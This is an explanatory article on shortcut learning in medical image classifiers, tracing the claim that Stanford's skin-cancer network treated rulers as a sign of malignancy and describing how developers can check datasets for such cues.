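# Shortcut learning in medical imaging: the skin-cancer classifier and the ruler

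## How a classifier comes to use a cue other than the disease

Shortcut learning is a trained model's tendency to base its output on something that accompanies the right answer in its training data, instead of on what its developers meant it to recognise. In medical imaging, a model that seems to detect a disease may partly be detecting something else, such as a ruler beside a mole or a drainage tube in the chest of a patient already being treated. Such a model can score well in testing and then fail in a hospital where the ruler or tube doesn't accompany the disease. The best-known example concerns rulers in the photographs used to develop a skin-cancer classifier at Stanford University.

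### Training and testing an image classifier

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixels of an image and returns a score for each possible category, such as 0.8 for "malignant" and 0.2 for "benign". Most current classifiers for medical images are neural networks, long chains of simple arithmetic whose result depends on very many adjustable values called parameters. Developers collect images that already have a diagnosis, called the label, and a training procedure uses them to set the parameters, without anyone writing a rule for what melanoma looks like.

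*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) outlines this procedure, which is a loop. The parameters start at random values. The network scores a training image, a formula called the loss function compares the score with the label, and an optimiser adjusts the parameters to make the next prediction slightly better. For two categories, the usual loss is log(1 + exp(−y·f(x))), where y is the label, +1 for malignant and −1 for benign, and f(x) is the network's output. The loss is close to zero when the output is large and has the right sign, and it grows as the output moves in the wrong direction. It depends only on the output and the label, so it doesn't measure which part of the image produced the output.

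A network with enough parameters can memorise its training images, so a good score on them is little evidence that it can classify new ones. Developers therefore hold back some images, usually chosen at random, and test the finished model on those. A test set is internal if its images come from the same sources as the training images, and external if they come from hospitals or collections that supplied no training images.

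Sensitivity is the share of malignant cases that the model calls malignant, and specificity is the share of benign cases that it calls benign. Accuracy alone can mislead. If 5 lesions in 100 are malignant, a program that calls everything benign is right 95% of the time but finds no cancer. Sensitivity and specificity both depend on the threshold, the score above which the model's output counts as "malignant". Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity but lowers specificity. The AUC (area under the curve) does not depend on the choice of threshold. It is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen diseased case above a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counting half. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect.

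### A rule that reads only the ruler

Suppose a collection of 1,000 photographs, half showing malignant lesions, comes from a clinic where doctors tend to lay a ruler beside moles that worry them. The figures are invented.

| | Ruler | No ruler | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malignant | 200 | 300 | 500 |
| Benign | 50 | 450 | 500 |

A rule that labels a photograph malignant if it contains a ruler and benign otherwise is right about 200 malignant and 450 benign photographs, or 65% of the total. Its sensitivity is 200 out of 500, or 40%, and its specificity is 450 out of 500, or 90%. Its AUC is 0.65, which is clearly better than chance on this collection, even though the rule uses no information about skin.

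A network can use the ruler together with the lesion, so the ruler can still be useful in training even though it alone would give only 65% accuracy, too low for a product. Training reinforces any cue that lowers the loss further, even slightly, as the ruler does in this collection.

### What makes a cue a shortcut

Geirhos and colleagues classify the rules a network could learn by how well they generalize. Many rules do not fit the training data. Some fit the training images but fail on held-out images from the same source, and these rely on what the authors call overfitting features. Shortcuts work on the held-out images too, but fail when conditions change systematically. The intended solution also works under the changed conditions.

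Geirhos and colleagues illustrate this with a toy task, telling pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A small network learned the task and did very well on new pictures with the same layout. When the researchers moved the shapes to other positions, its accuracy fell to chance because it had learned location instead of shape. Counting white pixels would also have worked on the training pictures, since the moons were smaller. Those pictures fit all three rules equally well, so nothing in them identifies shape as the intended one.

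The intended cue is the visible sign of disease that developers want the model to use. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the diagnosis in the data used to build and test the model, but not because of the disease, so it can fail elsewhere. Many shortcuts are artefacts, which are things in the image that are not part of the patient's tissue. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) lists surgical markings on skin images and chest drains on X-rays among the cues that earlier studies found to induce shortcut learning.

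A dataset can contain such a cue without it affecting a particular model. Steinmann and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, call the association in the data a spurious correlation, and use the word "shortcut" only when a model relies on it. They also distinguish associations that exist in the world from those that data collection creates. The association between rulers and malignancy can arise either way. If a clinic's doctors measure the moles that worry them, the association is part of the clinic's routine, and collecting ten times as many photographs there would not remove it. If someone builds a dataset by combining malignant images from a hospital that uses rulers with benign images from one that does not, the combination creates the association, and a different choice of sources would remove it.

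A random split cannot expose the problem in either case, because the test set will have much the same association between cue and diagnosis as the training set. If 200 of the 1,000 photographs are set aside at random, the test set will hold about 100 malignant lesions, 40 of them with a ruler, and about 100 benign ones, 10 of them with a ruler. The ruler rule will score about 65% there as well. Delzer and Bender (2026) point out in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* that developers also choose between candidate models on images with the same false associations, so high scores persist through the whole process and overstate how well the model will do elsewhere. Few cases could reveal the shortcut. Benign lesions with a ruler are one group, meaning a set of cases that share a diagnosis and a cue, and a model that got all ten of them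 wrong would lose only five percentage points of accuracy.

### Why easily learned cues win

Whether a network relies on the ruler or on another cue that would lower the loss depends on how well each cue predicts the label and how easily the network can pick it up. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, call these properties predictivity and availability, and varied them separately. In one experiment, every image contained a circle and a square, and the colour of each helped predict the label. The square's colour indicated the correct label 90% of the time. ResNet-18, a standard image network, relied too heavily on the circle when it was larger than the square. When the circle was four times the square's size, the network did so even if the circle's colour predicted the label less reliably than the square's.

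When two cues are correlated, even the best possible classifier gives some weight to the weaker one. Hermann and colleagues therefore define shortcut bias as how much more a model relies on the easy cue than a statistically optimal classifier does. In their artificial data, linear models showed little of this bias. Adding a single layer of nonlinear units, which every modern network has, produced it, and deeper networks showed more.

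*Beyond Distribution Shift* (Murali, Puli and colleagues, 2023) gives a cleaner demonstration. The researchers stacked two small pictures into one image. The lower picture, a coat or a dress, was the cue the network was meant to use. The upper picture matched the label perfectly during training but was otherwise unrelated to it. With handwritten digits on top, a network scored 99.95% on held-out images of the same design, but only 50.75%, about chance, once the researchers blanked out the digits. With photographs of aeroplanes and cars on top, which are harder for the network to tell apart than the clothes are, it scored 99.12% before blanking and 98.95% after. The digits and the photographs predicted the label equally well, but the network relied only on the digits, which were easier to tell apart.

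Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, had reported an extreme version of the effect using images of digits stacked on vehicles, where either half was enough to give the label. Shuffling the digits among the test images reduced their networks to guessing, while shuffling the vehicles made practically no difference. Later work suggests that this all-or-nothing pattern is partly due to the artificial data. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) summarises research on ResNets trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. In these networks, simpler features tend to appear earlier in training and to matter more, but complex ones still contribute. A ruler's straight edge and evenly spaced ticks look like an easier cue than a melanoma's irregular border, though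 none of these experiments used rulers.

A model can rely on a shortcut even when the intended cue is perfectly reliable. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a simple linear model trained on 1,000 examples, each a list of 300 numbers. One number matched the label exactly. Another agreed with the label 90% of the time but was ten times as large, and the remaining 298 were random noise. The model classified every training example correctly but scored below 40% on test data in which the large number usually disagreed with the label.

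The model relies on the shortcut because, of the many perfect solutions to data like these, ordinary training moves towards the one that separates the two classes by a fixed margin with the smallest possible weights. Because the shortcut number is large, a small weight on it separates about 900 examples. The remaining 100 or so have the wrong shortcut value, and the model can fit them using chance patterns in their noise. Those patterns don't help on new examples, where accuracy was about 90% when the shortcut agreed with the label and about 30% when it did not. Puli and colleagues found the same dependence on the shortcut in neural networks, although their proof covers only the linear case.

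The amount of training data matters as well. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the labels. A rule p has a total cost of

L(p) + N × D(p),

where L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the rule itself, N is the number of training images, and D(p) is the average number of extra bits per image needed to correct the rule's imperfect predictions. To take invented numbers, let a simple rule cost 100 bits plus 0.3 per image, and a more complicated and more accurate one 1,100 bits plus 0.05 per image. The two totals meet at 4,000 images. Below that the simple rule is cheaper, and above it the complicated one is.

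Marty and colleagues tested the idea on handwritten digits that also carried a colour and a small watermark. The dataset sizes at which trained networks switched from one cue to another closely matched the predictions, with a correlation of 0.976. With little data the networks relied on colour, which was easy to learn but unreliable, and with more data they moved to the shape of the digit. But in a second set-up, where the watermarks predicted the label better than the shape did, still more data moved the networks from shape to watermarks. The watermarks differed between the simulated sources of images, much as scanner settings differ between hospitals. A larger dataset can therefore stop a network using one shortcut but give it enough data to learn another. It is not known how far the result applies to photographs of skin. The theory also assumes that networks switch cues abruptly, whereas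 the real networks shifted gradually and used a blend of cues near the crossover.

### Partial reliance, and what happens in another clinic

A blend is also the likelier case in medicine. Return to the 1,000 photographs and suppose a model that judges the lesion properly and then adjusts its judgement for the ruler. The adjustment is easiest to follow in odds, the probability of malignancy divided by the probability of its absence. A ruler appears in 40% of malignant photographs and 10% of benign ones, so finding one multiplies the odds by 40/10, or 4. A lesion that looks 20% likely to be malignant has odds of 0.25. With a ruler beside it the odds become 1, and the probability rises to 50%. Without a ruler the multiplier is 60/90, or two thirds, and the probability drops to about 14%. (This assumes that among lesions with the same diagnosis the ruler is unrelated to appearance. In practice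 doctors reach for the ruler partly because of how the mole looks, so the true adjustment would be smaller.)

This adjustment is correct in the clinic that supplied the photographs. Under that assumption, half of the lesions that look 20% likely to be malignant and have a ruler beside them turn out to be malignant, and a model that makes the adjustment performs better in training and on the internal test set than one that does not.

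Then a second clinic buys the model, and its staff photograph every lesion with a ruler. The ruler no longer helps distinguish malignant lesions from benign ones, but the model still multiplies the odds of malignancy by 4. If the threshold is 50%, the model flags every lesion that looks at least 20% likely to be malignant. Sensitivity rises, specificity falls, and patients with harmless moles undergo biopsies. The pure ruler rule would call every lesion malignant, giving a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 0%. In a third clinic that never uses rulers, the model misses cancers that look between 50% and 60% likely to be malignant, and the pure ruler rule misses every cancer.

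The AUC would not reflect the false alarms. Multiplying every patient's odds by the same number does not change how the patients are ranked, so the AUC in the second clinic is what the model can achieve from the lesions alone.

Murali and colleagues found something close to partial reliance in a network trained on real X-rays to detect pneumothorax, which is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it by inserting a drain. When the network separated pneumothorax patients from the same group of healthy patients, its AUC was 0.94 for those with a drain and 0.74 for those without. Since 0.74 is well above chance, the network had learned to use more than the drain. Patients with drains may also differ from the others in how severe their condition is, so the drain may not explain the whole gap.

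A network may also encode a cue without using it in the diagnosis. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), a review of large pretrained models, distinguishes encoding a cue from relying on it. Among other evidence, it cites PathoROB, which tested 20 models for microscope images of tissue on 99,392 image patches from 34 medical centres. Several of the models grouped the patches more by centre than by biology. Such grouping makes a shortcut possible, but to find out whether a diagnosis depends on the centre, researchers have to change the suspected cue, keep the clinical content fixed and see whether the output changes.

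### Overfitting, wrong labels and risk factors

Overfitting is easy to confuse with shortcut learning. An overfitted model has learned details peculiar to its training images and does badly on the internal test set, whereas a model that relies on a shortcut does well there. The two can occur together, as in the experiment by Puli and colleagues, where the model used the shortcut for most examples and memorised the exceptions.

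A label is wrong if it gives the incorrect diagnosis, such as "benign" for a melanoma. A classifier can learn a shortcut even when every label is correct. The ruler rule would score 65% on the 1,000 photographs even if every diagnosis had been confirmed.

A legitimate risk factor is linked to the disease itself. Sun-damaged skin around a lesion indicates years of exposure that raise the chance of skin cancer, and it does so at other hospitals too, while a ruler does not affect the chance of cancer. Steinmann and colleagues stress that which cues are relevant depends on the task. For example, a model may use the surrounding skin if it is meant to estimate a patient's overall risk, but not if it is meant to judge the lesion alone. Patient attributes such as age or skin tone are harder to classify as relevant or irrelevant.

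## The ruler in the Stanford skin-cancer photographs

The ruler example comes from a group at Stanford University. In 2017, Esteva, Kuprel and colleagues reported in *Nature* that a neural network could tell malignant from benign skin lesions about as well as board-certified dermatologists. Their paper, *Dermatologist-level classification of skin cancer with deep neural networks*, does not mention rulers. Members of the group later described the problem briefly in an interview and in a letter to a medical journal, but gave no measurements.

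### The classifier and its test

The group assembled 129,450 images covering 2,032 diseases from 18 open-access online collections and Stanford's medical center. Most were ordinary photographs, but 3,374 were dermoscopy images, taken through a lit magnifying instrument held to the skin. Dermatologists had labelled the images in the online collections, sometimes without a biopsy to confirm the diagnosis.

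The researchers started with Inception v3, a Google network already trained to sort about 1.28 million everyday photographs into 1,000 categories. They removed its final layer and retrained the whole network on the skin images, a procedure called transfer learning. They shrank every image to 299 by 299 pixels and trained the network on many variants of each, rotated to a random angle, cropped and sometimes flipped. These variants discourage a network from relying on an object's orientation, but a ruler stays in the picture unless the crop cuts it off.

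The network gave a probability for each of 757 training classes into which the researchers had grouped the diseases, such as amelanotic melanoma (melanoma with little or no pigment), rather than choosing directly between "malignant" and "benign". The researchers then added up the probabilities of all the melanoma classes to get the overall probability of melanoma. When sorting images into nine broad disease groups, a network trained on the fine classes was right 55.4% of the time, against 48.9% for one trained on the nine groups. Two dermatologists scored 53.3% and 55.0%. Many of the labels in this test had not been confirmed by biopsy, so the researchers took the result only as a sign that the network was learning something relevant.

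The main test used 1,942 images with biopsy-proven diagnoses. (These and the 127,463 training and validation images add up to 129,405, but the paper gives a total of 129,450, perhaps because two digits were swapped.) One task was to separate keratinocyte carcinomas, the most common skin cancers, from seborrheic keratoses, which are harmless growths. The other two were to separate melanomas from benign moles, one using ordinary photographs and the other using dermoscopy images. Dermatologists judged a sample from each test set.

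| Task | Sample: malignant / benign | Dermatologists | Full test set: malignant / benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carcinoma or keratosis, photographs | 65 / 70 | 25 | 450 / 257 |
| Melanoma or mole, photographs | 33 / 97 | 22 | 58 / 167 |
| Melanoma or mole, dermoscopy | 71 / 40 | 21 | 88 / 922 |

For each image, the dermatologists said whether they would biopsy or treat the lesion or reassure the patient. The network's AUC was above 0.91 on every task. Most dermatologists' results lay below the network's curve, so at some threshold it could match a doctor's sensitivity with higher specificity. On the full test sets, the AUC changed by less than 0.03.

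### Whether the test sources were new to the network

The test images came from Stanford Hospital, the University of Edinburgh's Dermofit Image Library and the International Skin Imaging Collaboration's (ISIC) public archive of skin-lesion images. Esteva and colleagues call these repositories independent and state that no lesion appears both in the test sets and in the training or validation images. But they also list all three among the sources of the whole dataset, which includes the test images, so the list doesn't show whether these sources supplied training images too.

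Two details suggest that the training and test images shared sources. The dermoscopy test used 1,010 of the dataset's 3,374 dermoscopy images, which left more than 2,300 for training and validation, although the paper does not identify the collections they came from. According to the data availability statement, the training and validation images are not public, but other researchers may be able to obtain some data with Stanford Hospital's permission. Neither detail is conclusive enough to classify the test sets confidently as internal or external.

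Keeping all photographs of a lesion in either the training set or the test set stops a network from scoring well by recognising a lesion it has seen before. But if a clinic tends to measure worrying moles, rulers would still appear beside them in both sets, as they would with a random split. Testing on images from new hospitals might not have exposed this cue either, because doctors in Edinburgh, for example, may also measure the lesions that worry them.

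### What the researchers said about rulers

Roberto Novoa, a Stanford dermatologist and co-author of the *Nature* paper, gave the earliest account of the ruler problem in a 2017 interview with the news website The Daily Beast. The article explicitly places the problem in the *Nature* study, which tested the group's network against dermatologists. According to the article, dermatologists measured lesions that they thought might be tumours, so an image with a ruler was more likely to show a cancer, and the network was more likely to call a lesion malignant when a ruler was present. However, the sentence about the network's behaviour is the reporter's paraphrase. Novoa's quoted words are about the doctors, who tended to take measurements "only for lesions that were a cause for concern".

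Doctors put a ruler beside a suspicious lesion because distance and zoom vary, so a photograph without a scale does not show the lesion's size. Diameter is one of the signs in the ABCDE melanoma checklist, which *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) lists as asymmetry, border, colour, diameter and evolving. Treatment recommendations also depend on size. Dermatology Times, a trade magazine, describes a study in which measuring with a ruler was significantly more accurate than estimating by eye, although dermatologists estimated better than students and junior doctors. Doctors have less reason to measure a mole that looks harmless. *CAMEO* (Attia and Mukherjee, 2026) describes the same habit in dermoscopy, where clinicians place an adhesive ruler beside the lesions that worry them.

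A ruler in the picture is therefore a sign that a doctor found the lesion suspicious, and a network that responds to it is using part of a dermatologist's judgement. That judgement would be missing if people used the network on their phones outside the clinic, as Esteva and colleagues had in mind. A network could in principle also use the ruler legitimately, by reading the lesion's diameter from the tick marks as a doctor does. The Stanford researchers describe a response to the ruler's presence, but they give no test that would distinguish it from a response to the lesion's measured size.

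In October 2018, Narla, Kuprel and colleagues published *Automated Classification of Skin Lesions*, a letter in the *Journal of Investigative Dermatology* commenting on two other letters about the promise and pitfalls of automated diagnosis. They warned that photographs of skin vary in angle, lighting, sharpness and the presence of pen marks or rulers, and that an algorithm will use such features unless its developers take them into account. As an example, they wrote that their algorithm "appeared more likely to interpret images with rulers as malignant". They explained that images with rulers were more likely to be malignant in their dataset.

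This is the nearest thing to a primary source, and its wording is cautious. The researchers "noted" in passing, during an argument about unstandardised photographs, that the algorithm "appeared" to behave this way. They refer to "our work" and "our dataset" without naming the *Nature* network. They probably mean that network, because Brett Kuprel, Novoa and Justin Ko co-wrote both publications and Novoa had already made the connection in his interview. However, by 2018 the group could have been describing a later version of it.

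The magazine *Cancer World* later printed the ruler passage as a statement by Ko, but the wording is almost identical to the letter's, so it adds no separate observation. The same article cites the *Nature* paper among studies in which classifiers outperformed doctors, and does not connect it with the rulers. All the testimony comes from members of one research group, who had little to gain by reporting a fault in their own work.

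### How retellings changed the finding

Popular versions of the story are more dramatic. *AI and the ruler* (Alex, 2023), a post on the website Weird Universe, traces the story back to the letter and quotes a version in which saliency methods revealed that a ruler influenced the model more than anything else. Saliency methods produce heat maps that mark the pixels credited with influencing the output. In another version, the researchers had accidentally trained a ruler detector.

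The passage in the letter supports neither version. In it, Narla and colleagues do not explain how they noticed the effect, and they do not rank the ruler against other cues. The phrase "more likely to interpret images with rulers as malignant" could describe a network that relies mostly on the lesion and raises its score somewhat when a ruler is present.

The version that Alex quotes also explains the mistake by saying that images of cancerous lesions include a ruler for scale, as if they all did. The researchers made a different claim, that images with rulers were more likely to be malignant. For example, in the previous section's 1,000 invented photographs, 200 of the 250 with a ruler (80%) show a malignant lesion, but most of the malignant lesions have no ruler.

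Taken alone, the saliency maps that the group published suggested that rulers were not a problem. To make them, Esteva and colleagues calculated how strongly the loss would respond to a small change in each pixel's red, green and blue values, and combined the three results into one number per pixel. Darker spots on the maps indicate a stronger response. They reported that the network focused on the lesions and not on the background or healthy skin.

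The maps are weak evidence of that too. The paper presents nine, one for each disease group, as examples and not as a random sample. All nine photographs were validation images from the website DermQuest, so none came from the biopsy-proven test sets. The paper does not indicate whether any of them contained a ruler, and a map of a photograph without a ruler cannot show how the network responds to one. Heat maps can also mislead about what a network uses. The maps and the later remarks about rulers may therefore both be accurate descriptions of different images.

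### How much the rulers could have contributed

None of the three sources, the *Nature* paper, Novoa's interview and the passage in the letter, gives a count of rulers by diagnosis or an estimate of how much the published accuracy depended on rulers. Nor do they report a paired test, in which researchers add or remove a ruler and compare the network's outputs. Other teams have run similar paired tests on their own classifiers. For *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, researchers pasted two common rulers onto every test image and measured how much the outputs changed. Another team photographed the same moles with and without ink marks. These results cannot be transferred to the Stanford network because it was trained on different images.

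Counts from the public ISIC images at least make the Stanford account plausible. *Interpretations are useful* (2019) reports some sort of measure in 13% of the cancerous images and 5% of the benign ones, based on what it calls a very rough count. Both networks it examined had learned to use the measure. *ICON decomposition* (2026) gives a correlation of 0.18 between rulers and melanoma in the 25,331 training images of the 2019 ISIC challenge, where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one. That analysis relied on annotations of only 260 rulers, about 1% of the images, which is far fewer than the rough count would suggest. The two papers probably differ in which images they cover or in what they count as a ruler, but both show a positive association. In another network for skin lesions, *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* identifies a component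 that responds to measurement scales and contributes slightly more to "melanoma" than to other outputs. Red skin and blue plasters strongly influenced that network's "other" category.

Simple arithmetic makes the "ruler detector" version hard to believe. A rule that reads only the ruler has an AUC of

0.5 + (m − b) / 2,

where m is the share of malignant images with a ruler and b is the share of benign images with one. To reach 0.91, the two shares would have to differ by 82 percentage points, as they would if rulers appeared in 90% of malignant and 8% of benign images. They would have to differ by about that much in all three of Stanford's tests. With the shares from the rough ISIC count, 13% and 5%, the AUC would be 0.54. Without a count from Stanford's own images, nobody can rule out a much stronger association there, but an association strong enough to explain the whole result would have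 been hard to overlook.

Partial reliance is much harder to exclude, because it would barely change the AUC. Suppose that a network judging only the lesion reaches an AUC of 0.900, that its scores follow bell curves of equal width for malignant and benign lesions, and that, among lesions with the same diagnosis, the presence of a ruler is unrelated to the lesion's appearance. If rulers appear in 13% of malignant and 5% of benign images, using them optimally raises the AUC to about 0.903. If they appear in 40% and 10%, as in the previous section's invented clinic, it rises to about 0.917. These figures are illustrations, not estimates for Stanford, but they suggest that the network could have used rulers even if nearly all of its published AUC came from other features of the images, which may include other shortcuts.

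The effect on a single patient can be larger. If 13% of malignant and 5% of benign photographs contain a ruler, its presence multiplies the odds of malignancy by 2.6, which raises an estimated probability of 20% to 39%. The absence of a ruler lowers that estimate only to about 19%, so the main danger would be false alarms in clinics that measure every mole. Both shifts would be larger if the network gave the ruler more weight than the data justify, as networks did with easy cues in the experiments by Hermann and colleagues.

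The way the group chose its test images may have weakened the cue. Every lesion in the main test had been biopsied, so most of the benign ones had presumably worried a doctor too. If doctors tend to measure the lesions that worry them, rulers should distinguish malignant from benign lesions less well in this test than in a collection full of moles that nobody found suspicious. The network could then have learned the association from its broader training set and gained little from it in the test. However, The Daily Beast places the problem in the "set of biopsy images", though a reporter may have used that phrase loosely.

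Another team should be able to count the rulers in the test images, which Esteva and colleagues say are available from the ISIC archive and the Edinburgh library. The team would also need the trained network to measure how strongly it responded to the rulers, and the training photographs to measure how strongly rulers were associated with malignancy in training. Esteva and colleagues used those photographs with permission and could not make them public.

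## Checking a dataset for cues that predict the diagnosis

Developers can count the rulers in their own images before they train a model, although outsiders cannot do this for Stanford's training photographs. Developers can also test whether the diagnosis is predictable from things that should not reveal it, such as the type of camera or a photograph with the lesion covered.

### Where the images of each class came from

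The developer first lists the sources of the images and records how many malignant and benign images each one supplied, which cameras its staff used, why they took the photographs, how they established the diagnosis and how the files were processed afterwards. If the malignant and benign images differ in any of these respects, the difference could leave a trace that a network can learn.

Daneshjou, Smith and colleagues (2021) report in *Lack of Transparency and Potential Bias in Artificial Intelligence Data Sets* that the melanoma labels in ISIC's public 2016 and 2017 challenge datasets came from pathology, the examination of removed tissue, and the benign mole labels from expert consensus. So every melanoma patient had a biopsy or an operation, but some patients with benign moles may not have. If staff mark lesions with ink before cutting, ink will appear more often in the malignant images.

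Outsiders often cannot draw up this list. Daneshjou and colleagues reviewed 70 studies of skin-image models from 2015 to 2020 and estimated that three quarters of the roughly 1.07 million images were private. Some researchers mixed private and public images without reporting how many images or diagnoses came from each source, and others did not name their sources. Daneshjou and colleagues recommend that developers who cannot share their images at least describe the clinics, cameras, processing steps and photograph quality.

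### Counting artefacts by diagnosis

Next, a reviewer records which artefacts appear in a random sample of images from each diagnosis. *Targeted Data Augmentation for bias mitigation* (2023) lists hair, frames, rulers, pen marks and gel drops in ISIC's 2020 collection, and this is a reasonable starting list for dermoscopy. The reviewer should not know the diagnoses, because someone who expects rulers beside melanomas may look harder for them there.

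The counts have to be separate for each diagnosis. In a 2018 letter, *Automated Dermatological Diagnosis*, Navarrete-Dechent, Dusza and colleagues reported ink marks in 28% of the malignant images and 19.3% of the benign images in another group's test set. By the formula used earlier for rulers, a classifier that used only the ink marks would have an AUC of about 0.54 on those images. The presence of ink would multiply the odds of malignancy by 28/19.3, or 1.45, which would raise an estimated probability from 20% to 27%.

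With a small sample, a developer can miss a difference of this size or find one that doesn't exist. If the developer labels 100 malignant and 100 benign images and the true rates are 28% and 19.3%, the standard error of the difference is about 6 percentage points, so a gap of 8.7 points could easily arise by chance. With 1,000 images of each class, the standard error falls to 1.9 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level, the developer would need about 370 images of each class.

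The developer should also make the counts separately for each source, because pooling can create an association that no clinic has. In this invented example, clinic A marks 40% of all its lesions with ink and clinic B never uses ink:

| | Malignant images | With ink | Benign images | With ink |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 400 | 160 (40%) | 100 | 40 (40%) |
| Clinic B | 100 | 0 | 400 | 0 |
| Both | 500 | 160 (32%) | 500 | 40 (8%) |

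Ink is unrelated to malignancy within each clinic, but in the pooled images it is four times as common beside malignant lesions as beside benign ones. It predicts the diagnosis only because it identifies clinic A. If the clinics' photographs also differ in lighting or sharpness, a network could use those differences to identify the clinic even after the ink is erased.

### Predicting the diagnosis without the pixels

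People cannot see every difference between sources, so the developer also lists each image's source, camera, date, width, height, file format and degree of compression in a spreadsheet. The developer then fits a simple statistical model to predict the diagnosis from these properties alone. If the model's AUC on held-out cases is well above 0.5, the properties help predict the diagnosis, and a network may be able to infer some of them from the image.

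*Investigating the ABCDE Rule in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Bolelli, Lumetti and colleagues, 2025) combines two ISIC challenge datasets. Melanoma appears in 17.8% of the 25,331 images in the 2019 dataset and 1.8% of the 33,126 images in the 2020 dataset. The 2019 dataset therefore supplies about 88% of the melanoma images in the combined collection, but only 39% of the other images. Predicting melanoma solely from which dataset an image belongs to would give an AUC of about 0.75.

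A network does not receive the name of the dataset, so it can use this association only if the images differ. Bolelli and colleagues cropped every image to a square and resized it, which removes differences in dimensions but not necessarily in sharpness or colour. Networks can pick up such differences in other kinds of medical image. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* cites early studies in which networks distinguished chest X-rays from different hospitals, and *SHORTKIT-ML*, which describes a toolkit for finding shortcuts, lists scanner identity as a cue for hip-fracture labels.

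### Training on images with the lesion hidden

Counts and spreadsheets cover only the cues someone thought to record. To look for others, a developer can hide the disease in every image, train a new network on the altered images and test it on images altered the same way. An AUC near 0.5 means this network learned nothing useful from outside the hidden area. A higher AUC means something there predicts the diagnosis, and comparing it with the AUC on full images gives a rough idea of how strongly.

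In *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets* (2019), Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues ran this test on 2,594 dermoscopy images from the ISIC archive and 872 from the Interactive Atlas of Dermoscopy, a teaching collection. They prepared four versions of every image, each 299 by 299 pixels.

| Version | What the researchers hid | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Full image | Nothing | Everything |
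| Only skin | The inside of the lesion | Its outline and the surrounding skin |
| Box | A rectangle around the lesion | Surrounding skin and a hint of the lesion's size |
| Large box | At least a 250 by 250 square centred on the lesion | Usually about 30% of the image |

For each version, the researchers trained Inception-v4, a standard image network, on a random 70% of a collection and tested it on the rest, repeating this with ten different splits. The full images gave the best results overall, and performance fell as the researchers hid more of each image. But with the large box on ISIC images, the AUC was still 0.71, according to Bissoto and colleagues' slides on the study. When they replaced every image with a black one, the AUC was 0.50, the score expected from guessing.

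Networks trained on the ISIC images and tested on the Atlas did worse, but they also stayed above chance when large boxes covered the lesions, so whatever they used was present in both collections. It is therefore less likely to be peculiar to one clinic, but it could still be an artefact found in both collections, as Bissoto and colleagues suspected.

They also compared the 0.71 with the 0.67 that 157 German dermatologists achieved on ISIC images. This comparison is loose, because the dermatologists judged a separate set of 100 images and had no chance to learn patterns specific to the collection. The comparison with the black images is more informative, because it rules out a fault in the test.

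A further experiment supports the suspicion that networks can do well on this collection by using the wrong cues. The researchers gave networks maps of features that dermatologists look for, such as streaks and pigment networks. Networks trained on these maps did worse than networks trained on the skin around the lesion, and adding the maps to the full images did not help. However, the maps were less detailed than a dermatologist's own description, which may partly explain these results.

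### How much of the remaining signal is legitimate

Bolelli and colleagues dispute the conclusion that the 0.71 came from artefacts. A black box that fits the lesion reveals its size, and larger lesions are more often malignant. The large box doesn't fully hide size, because a lesion that doesn't fit in a 250 by 250 square gets a bigger box.

To measure this effect, they used the share of each picture that the lesion or the box around it covered as a melanoma score, without a neural network. They did this for 10,426 test images from the combined ISIC collection and 25,849 images from the University Hospital of Modena.

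| Melanoma score | AUC, ISIC | AUC, Modena |
|---|---|---|
| Share covered by the lesion | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Share covered by a fitted box | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Share covered by a box filling at least 70% | 0.62 | 0.65 |

The values in the ISIC column could come partly from merging two datasets with different melanoma rates, if lesions also fill more of the picture in one of them. Modena's images come from a single hospital and give similar values, so merging is unlikely to explain the whole association.

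The objection explains much of the result, but probably not all of it. Box size alone gave 0.62 with large boxes, while Bissoto's networks reached 0.71. The two teams used different selections of ISIC images, so the 0.09 difference does not measure how much the networks relied on shortcuts. Bolelli and colleagues do not conclude that ISIC is free of bias.

It is also debatable whether a lesion's size in the picture is an intended cue. Few dermoscopy images contain a ruler, and without one, a lesion may fill the frame because it is large or because the doctor zoomed in. If doctors zoom in more on lesions that worry them, the lesion's size in the picture partly reflects their suspicion, as the presence of a ruler does.

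A developer can avoid most of this ambiguity by covering the same area in every image and excluding lesions that extend beyond it. If the covers must differ, the developer should compare the result with that of a network trained on the covers alone, rather than with the chance-level AUC of 0.5. Bolelli and colleagues trained two networks only on black-and-white silhouettes of the lesions and obtained AUCs of 0.80 and 0.85 on the ISIC test images. A hidden-lesion test that leaves the outline visible could therefore give a high AUC even if the images contained no rulers or ink.

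The surrounding skin may also hold legitimate information. Bissoto and colleagues thought this unlikely because standard melanoma checklists concern only the lesion. But sun damage and signs of age such as wrinkles may be legitimate cues for a model meant to estimate the patient's overall risk. To separate these signs from artefacts, a developer can repeat the test within a single source, using only images in which nobody found a ruler, ink or another artefact. If the AUC falls to 0.5, the signal probably came from the artefacts or from differences between sources. If it stays high, the skin itself or an unrecorded cue may be responsible.

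### Scrambling the image to estimate performance elsewhere

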